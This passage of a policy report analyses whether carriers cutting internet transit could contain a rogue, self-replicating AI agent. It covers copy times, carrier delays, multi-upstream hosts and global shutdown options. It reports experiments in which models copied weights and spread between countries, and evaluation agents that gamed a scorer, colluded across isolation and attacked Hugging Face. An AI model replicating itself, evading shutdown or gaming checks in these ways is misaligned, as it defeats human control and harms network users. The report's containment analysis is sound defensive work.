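| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Its developer's servers | 29 of 36 | 81% |

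These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 times, and it succeeded in 7% of its attempts when those refusals are counted. The GPT and Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's instead.

In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. Each copy was complete and needed nothing from the machine it came from.

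That chain worked, but most would have failed. When the researchers repeated it in the laboratory with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% for the first step to 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If each copy had only one try, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps, but a copy that nobody disturbs can try again.

These results show that models can now complete the whole sequence against weak targets, so part of the February judgment is out of date. The results don't show whether an agent could pass a cloud company's identity checks, because the agents took over machines instead of renting them.

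In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation acted on outside networks for several days. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that August. The report found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack grew out of attempts to fool the evaluation's automated scorer. METR did not investigate whether the agents had used their shared message board to attack anyone else.

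Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face reported cutting off access to its systems the next day. A transit cutoff would have been a clumsy response, because the agents ran in OpenAI's evaluation and their main message board was inside OpenAI's systems. Still, the incident weakens the February judgment that agents can't sustain long tasks, because hundreds of agents working together did things that single agents probably could not have done.

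*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) still describes AI capabilities as insufficient for a loss of control, but its source is the February assessment. It treats the replication experiments as early evidence about separate abilities.

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that in September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. Vishal Misra, a computing professor, said that the July agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the test systems had very lax security. This disagreement affects how likely anyone is to need a cutoff, but it hardly affects how one would work, because a carrier handles the same packets whatever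 caused an agent to send them.

### What an agent needs from a network

A website needs visitors to be able to find it. If carriers refuse its routes, it loses roughly the share of its audience that connects through them. People who can't open the site may give up, as many Kiwi Farms users did.

A rogue agent doesn't depend on visitors finding it, because it can start its own connections, from a different address each day if necessary. It also doesn't need to reach most of the internet directly, because a single outside machine with normal service can relay its messages. Losing contact with 95% of the internet would ruin most websites, but an agent could still do almost everything it did before. Partial route refusal is therefore much weaker against an agent than against a forum.

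Agents that work in text also send very little data. Language models read and write in word fragments called tokens, which average about four characters in English. An agent that exchanges 100 tokens a second therefore uses about 400 bytes (3.2 kilobits) a second, or 35 megabytes a day. A one-gigabit-per-second port could carry about 300,000 such streams, or 30,000 if encryption and packet headers made each one ten times larger.

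Congestion of the kind that may have followed Russia's rerouting would barely affect an agent that sends only a few kilobits a second. An agent that downloads software or images needs more capacity, but it can wait, unlike a person watching a video. A carrier also can't identify the first kind of agent by its traffic volume, because a quiet server sends about as much.

Unlike websites, some agents stop working if a cutoff separates them from their model. The Claude and GPT agents in the May experiments, for example, called a model on their developers' servers for every step. But the company that runs the model can also stop such an agent by closing its account, which is faster and affects nobody else. A cutoff would matter more for agents that run on their own copy of the model's weights.

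### How long copying takes

Of the things a rogue agent might do, only copying model weights needs a lot of bandwidth. The table shows how long copying would take at full speed for a large model, assumed to be one terabyte, and for Qwen3.6-27B, which takes up 54 gigabytes (27 billion parameters at two bytes each).

| Speed of the connection | 54 gigabytes | 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 12 hours | 9.3 days |
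| 100 megabits per second | 1.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 7 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 43 seconds | 13 minutes |

Cogent gave its Russian customers about a day's notice in March 2022, which is long enough for a one-gigabit connection to carry ten copies of a one-terabyte model. The campaigners against Kiwi Farms waited a week before taking a complaint to the next supplier, which would be far too slow against a rogue AI agent. The court order against the host 3FN is a better precedent because it required the upstream carriers to act immediately and without warning the customer.

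Even a sudden cutoff may come too late, because somebody would first have to notice the agent, work out where it was running and convince a carrier to act. In the intercontinental test, each step took 54 minutes on average, including the break-in and setting up the new copy.

Slowing the connection could be a useful first step. If an upstream carrier cut a suspect server from 1 gigabit per second to 10 megabits, copying a terabyte would take more than nine days instead of a little over two hours. The agent could still send text, but the server's owner would have time to investigate, and slowing the wrong server would do much less harm than cutting it off.

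Neither measure can keep a public model from spreading. In some of the May runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine. If a model is public, only its instructions and supporting software have to leave the original network, and these are small. A cutoff is most valuable when the weights are secret and have not yet left that network.

### Where copies can run

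Large models are easier to contain because they need scarce hardware. Holding a terabyte of weights in memory would take at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each, the kind used in the May experiments, and running the model would take more. Few small hosting companies have such machines to spare.

According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), shutting down an AI system is relatively straightforward technically if it runs only in data centers, but it is unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that has spread to many personal computers. The paper rates tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centers as feasible with existing technology, but chips that report their own location as far from ready.

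The May results suggest that hardware will become less of an obstacle. Qwen3.6-27B needed one processor and succeeded more often than Qwen3.5-122B, an earlier and much larger model that needed two. As small models improve, more machines can run a capable agent, so responders have more networks to watch.

### A small host with one upstream

Suppose that Host, the invented hosting company, buys transit only from Alder, a carrier in another country, and that a rogue agent runs on one of Host's servers. Alder can isolate the agent without help from any other carrier by ending Host's transit. The agent could then reach only the other machines at Host, but Host's other customers would go offline too.

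Alder could spare those customers by discarding only the traffic to and from the agent's address. This works if responders know the address and the agent has no access to Host's other servers. If they are wrong about either, they may believe they have contained an agent that is still online.

This is probably the most common of the three cases, since many internet providers have only one upstream. A cutoff also works best here, but it would only contain the agent. A copy with its own weights would keep running on the server and would be back online as soon as Host found another upstream. Cogent says it can install most services for customers like Host in under two weeks, so responders might have only days to get someone to the machine. They would also need to check the building for mobile and satellite connections, since either could carry an agent's text.

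The pressure on Host may matter more than the isolation. Host wants its customers back online, and the quickest way to get them there is to switch off one server. An abuse-tolerant host resists this pressure because it makes its money from the customers it protects. Host has no such reason to protect an agent that has taken over a server without paying. It might hesitate if the agent rented the server and paid well, or if nobody could show Host which server was the problem.

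Alder might also refuse to act without a formal order, as aurologic did. Responders could then ask North, Alder's only upstream, to refuse Host's routes. Host could still reach Alder's other customers and its peers, including Birch. A website at Host would lose nearly all its visitors, but an agent that controlled a machine at Birch would lose very little, because that machine could relay its traffic.

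### A host with upstreams in several countries

Now suppose Host has three upstreams, one each in Germany, Brazil and India, each buying from a different tier-1 carrier. If the German upstream drops Host, routers switch to the other two. If the Brazilian one follows, they send everything through the Indian one. Host pays more for this remaining connection and may have less capacity, so copying might slow down, but the agent's ordinary traffic continues.

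Isolating Host would require all three upstreams to end its transit, and no single court has power over all of them. Alternatively, the tier-1 carriers could refuse Host's routes, but Bhatia counts fourteen such carriers in at least eight countries. If even one kept accepting the routes, the agent could stay online, though most of Host's websites might become hard to reach. Either way, Host's other customers would lose service along with the agent, while the upstreams' other customers would notice nothing.

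A cutoff also takes longer when several companies must act. Suppose that the agent starts copying a terabyte at one gigabit per second when responders first call the carriers, and that each carrier acts independently after an exponentially distributed random delay. The table gives the chance that every carrier has acted before the copy finishes. The delays are assumed, not measured.

| Average delay per carrier | One carrier | Three carriers | Fourteen carriers |
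|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 71% | 20% |
| 6 hours | 31% | 3% | Almost zero |
| 1 day | 9% | Under 0.1% | Almost zero |

Three carriers would usually act in time if they took about an hour. If they took a day, they would almost never act in time, and the cutoff would isolate a network the agent had already left. The smaller Qwen model takes seven minutes to copy, so even a single carrier with an average delay of an hour would act in time in only about 11% of cases.

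The model may underestimate how likely carriers are to agree on a cutoff. Governments were divided over Russia, and carriers saw Kiwi Farms as a free speech question. But an agent attacking networks everywhere would give carriers in every country the same reason to act, so having upstreams in three countries would protect the host much less.

But the carriers would have to believe the warning. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the research organization RAND held in 2025, in which 50 current and former officials and analysts responded to an imaginary cyberattack. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. An Indian carrier that receives an American request to drop a customer might also be unsure who was responsible, and it couldn't find out by looking at the traffic.

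Without quick agreement, then, the agent will probably be slowed a little or move elsewhere. Agreement within an hour or two could contain it at Host, as in the single-upstream case.

### A customer of a national carrier

Suppose instead that Host connects through a national carrier like Rostelecom. That carrier can isolate Host as easily as Alder could. If it won't, the foreign carriers must either drop the whole national carrier or block Host specifically.

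How hard it is to block Host depends on whose addresses it uses. If Host has its own address block, foreign carriers can refuse the route to it. If Host uses addresses from the national carrier's larger block, there may be no separate route to refuse. In that case, each foreign carrier would have to discard packets for particular addresses at the edge of its network and update its list whenever Host changed addresses.

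Even if every foreign carrier did this perfectly, Host would remain connected to everyone inside the country. The agent could send its traffic through any other domestic machine it controlled whose routes were still open. Blocking one host would hardly affect an agent that had spread to a second network in the same country. The block could still be useful in the first hour, when the agent has only one machine and the weights are still on it.

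Cutting off the whole national carrier would not solve this either. Russia rerouted its traffic after the withdrawals of 2022, and a complete cutoff would hurt users across the country and in neighboring countries that depend on its transit. At best, a cutoff would confine the agent to one country, where it could still use a large domestic internet, including any data centers with suitable processors.

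Whether a rogue agent stays online depends almost entirely on the host state. A government that can shut off mobile internet across a region, as Russia's has done, can also order a carrier to disconnect one customer or send police to switch off the server.

Participants in the exercises also thought that an effective response to a rogue agent would require rapid cooperation with Beijing to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. In September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could save hours if an agent were running behind a Chinese carrier, but it wouldn't commit either government to act on a warning.

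### Switching off the machine

Turning off the server stops the copy of the agent running on it, which a transit cutoff can't do. If the authorities also seize the server, they may learn where the agent sent data and whether other copies exist. A cutoff could make these things harder to discover, because investigators can no longer watch whom the agent contacts.

Seizing the hardware requires someone on the spot and more precise information than a transit cutoff does. A carrier can act when responders know only which network the agent is on. An internet address usually identifies that network, but the network's operator may be the only one who knows which machine used the address. Barnett and colleagues list finding the hardware as one of the main tasks in an emergency and warn that it could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

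Seizure can also miss machines. Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers in the case against WorkTitans, but the company's network was still announcing addresses a week later. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the related point that powerful AI systems run on many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". OpenAI is aiming for fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems. These could be much quicker than a telephone call to a carrier, but they would only work on systems that OpenAI controls.

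Cutting the connection and turning off the machine work best together. An upstream can cut the connection within minutes of a request, without warning, and the data center's staff can then find the machine and turn it off. The order needs planning because staff who manage servers remotely may lose access when the connection goes down, in which case someone has to go to the building.

### Plans for a global shutdown

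If an agent has already spread to many countries, cutting off one host removes only the copies there. According to Air and colleagues, METR introduced the "rogue replication" threat model in 2024 for agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Stopping such an agent requires disabling every copy.

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that threatened humanity. It covers nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics, AI tools that hunt the rogue system, and three ways of shutting down the internet.

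| Method | Who would have to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tier-1 carriers withdraw their routes | Most or all tier-1 carriers, many of them outside the United States | A capable AI might arrange paths through smaller networks |
| The root servers of the domain name system go offline | Twelve operators, nine of them American | Stored records keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses |
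| Workers disconnect exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites | Private links and satellites would remain |

Vermeer doubts that any of these would work reliably, and all of them would disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services. Withdrawing routes would contain the AI but not eradicate it, and people would then have to organize its eradication without the internet.

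Route refusal against a single host depends on many of the same carriers, but each would only have to stop carrying one network's routes and could keep its other business. More carriers might agree to that, and they could reverse it in minutes if the warning turned out to be false. The paper leaves out local measures such as isolating networks or cutting power to data centers, although it describes them as probably critical to an overall strategy. Its pessimistic conclusions about global shutdowns therefore don't apply to a cutoff at one site.

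Barnett and colleagues also discuss emergency measures, but they do not include transit cutoffs. Besides finding the hardware, they want cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms to check customers' identities more strictly to limit the spread of rogue AI. Their last resorts include shutting down parts of the electrical grid. A transit cutoff would fall between these measures, since it is more disruptive than an identity check but affects far fewer people than a power cut.

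### Is a cutoff worth preparing?

One reason to prepare for a transit cutoff is that foreign governments lack other options when the host state is slow or uncooperative. They can't legally send police to a server there, but they may have power over the carriers that connect it. Participants in the RAND exercises thought it sensible to isolate potentially compromised data centers regardless of who was behind an attack. They also thought the United States lacked both a detailed plan for identifying and shutting down compromised systems and the capabilities to carry one out. Vermeer likewise concludes that governments need to coordinate before a crisis, because there would be no time to start during one.

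Preparation would also take little work. Somebody would need to know which carriers serve data centers with many AI processors, whom to call at night and what evidence each carrier would accept. Carriers would benefit from an agreement on who may send a cutoff request, since they have no staff who can judge whether an agent is dangerous.

Skeptics can answer that cutoffs work best where they are least needed. A small host with one upstream carrier is easy to cut off, but it will probably switch off the server itself if someone explains the problem. A host that resists may well have several upstreams or a protective government, in which case a cutoff is likely to come too late or be incomplete. The effort might do more good if it went into securing model weights and tracking AI chips, which could prevent the emergency.

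Once carriers have a procedure for disconnecting a network within an hour on a trusted party's word, governments may also want to use it against publishers they dislike. The Internet Society and EFF raised similar objections in the Russian and Kiwi Farms cases. The speed makes the risk of misuse worse, because a host can't contest the evidence before it loses its connection.

The skeptics are right that persuading fourteen tier-1 carriers to refuse one host's routes would take enormous effort and might barely hinder an agent with a machine on another network. They are less convincing about cutoffs at a single data center, which need few carriers and could keep a secret model from leaving during the hours when only one copy exists. Limiting each cutoff to a short period unless a court extends it would reduce the danger of misuse.

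Responders could find out in advance which data centers such a plan would work for. They could repeat the harmless test cutoffs from the 2024 routing draft *No Easy Way Out* on networks with many AI processors, which would reveal some backup connections that routing tables miss. But many of the original tests were inconclusive, so responders would still have to ask the operators of some sites.
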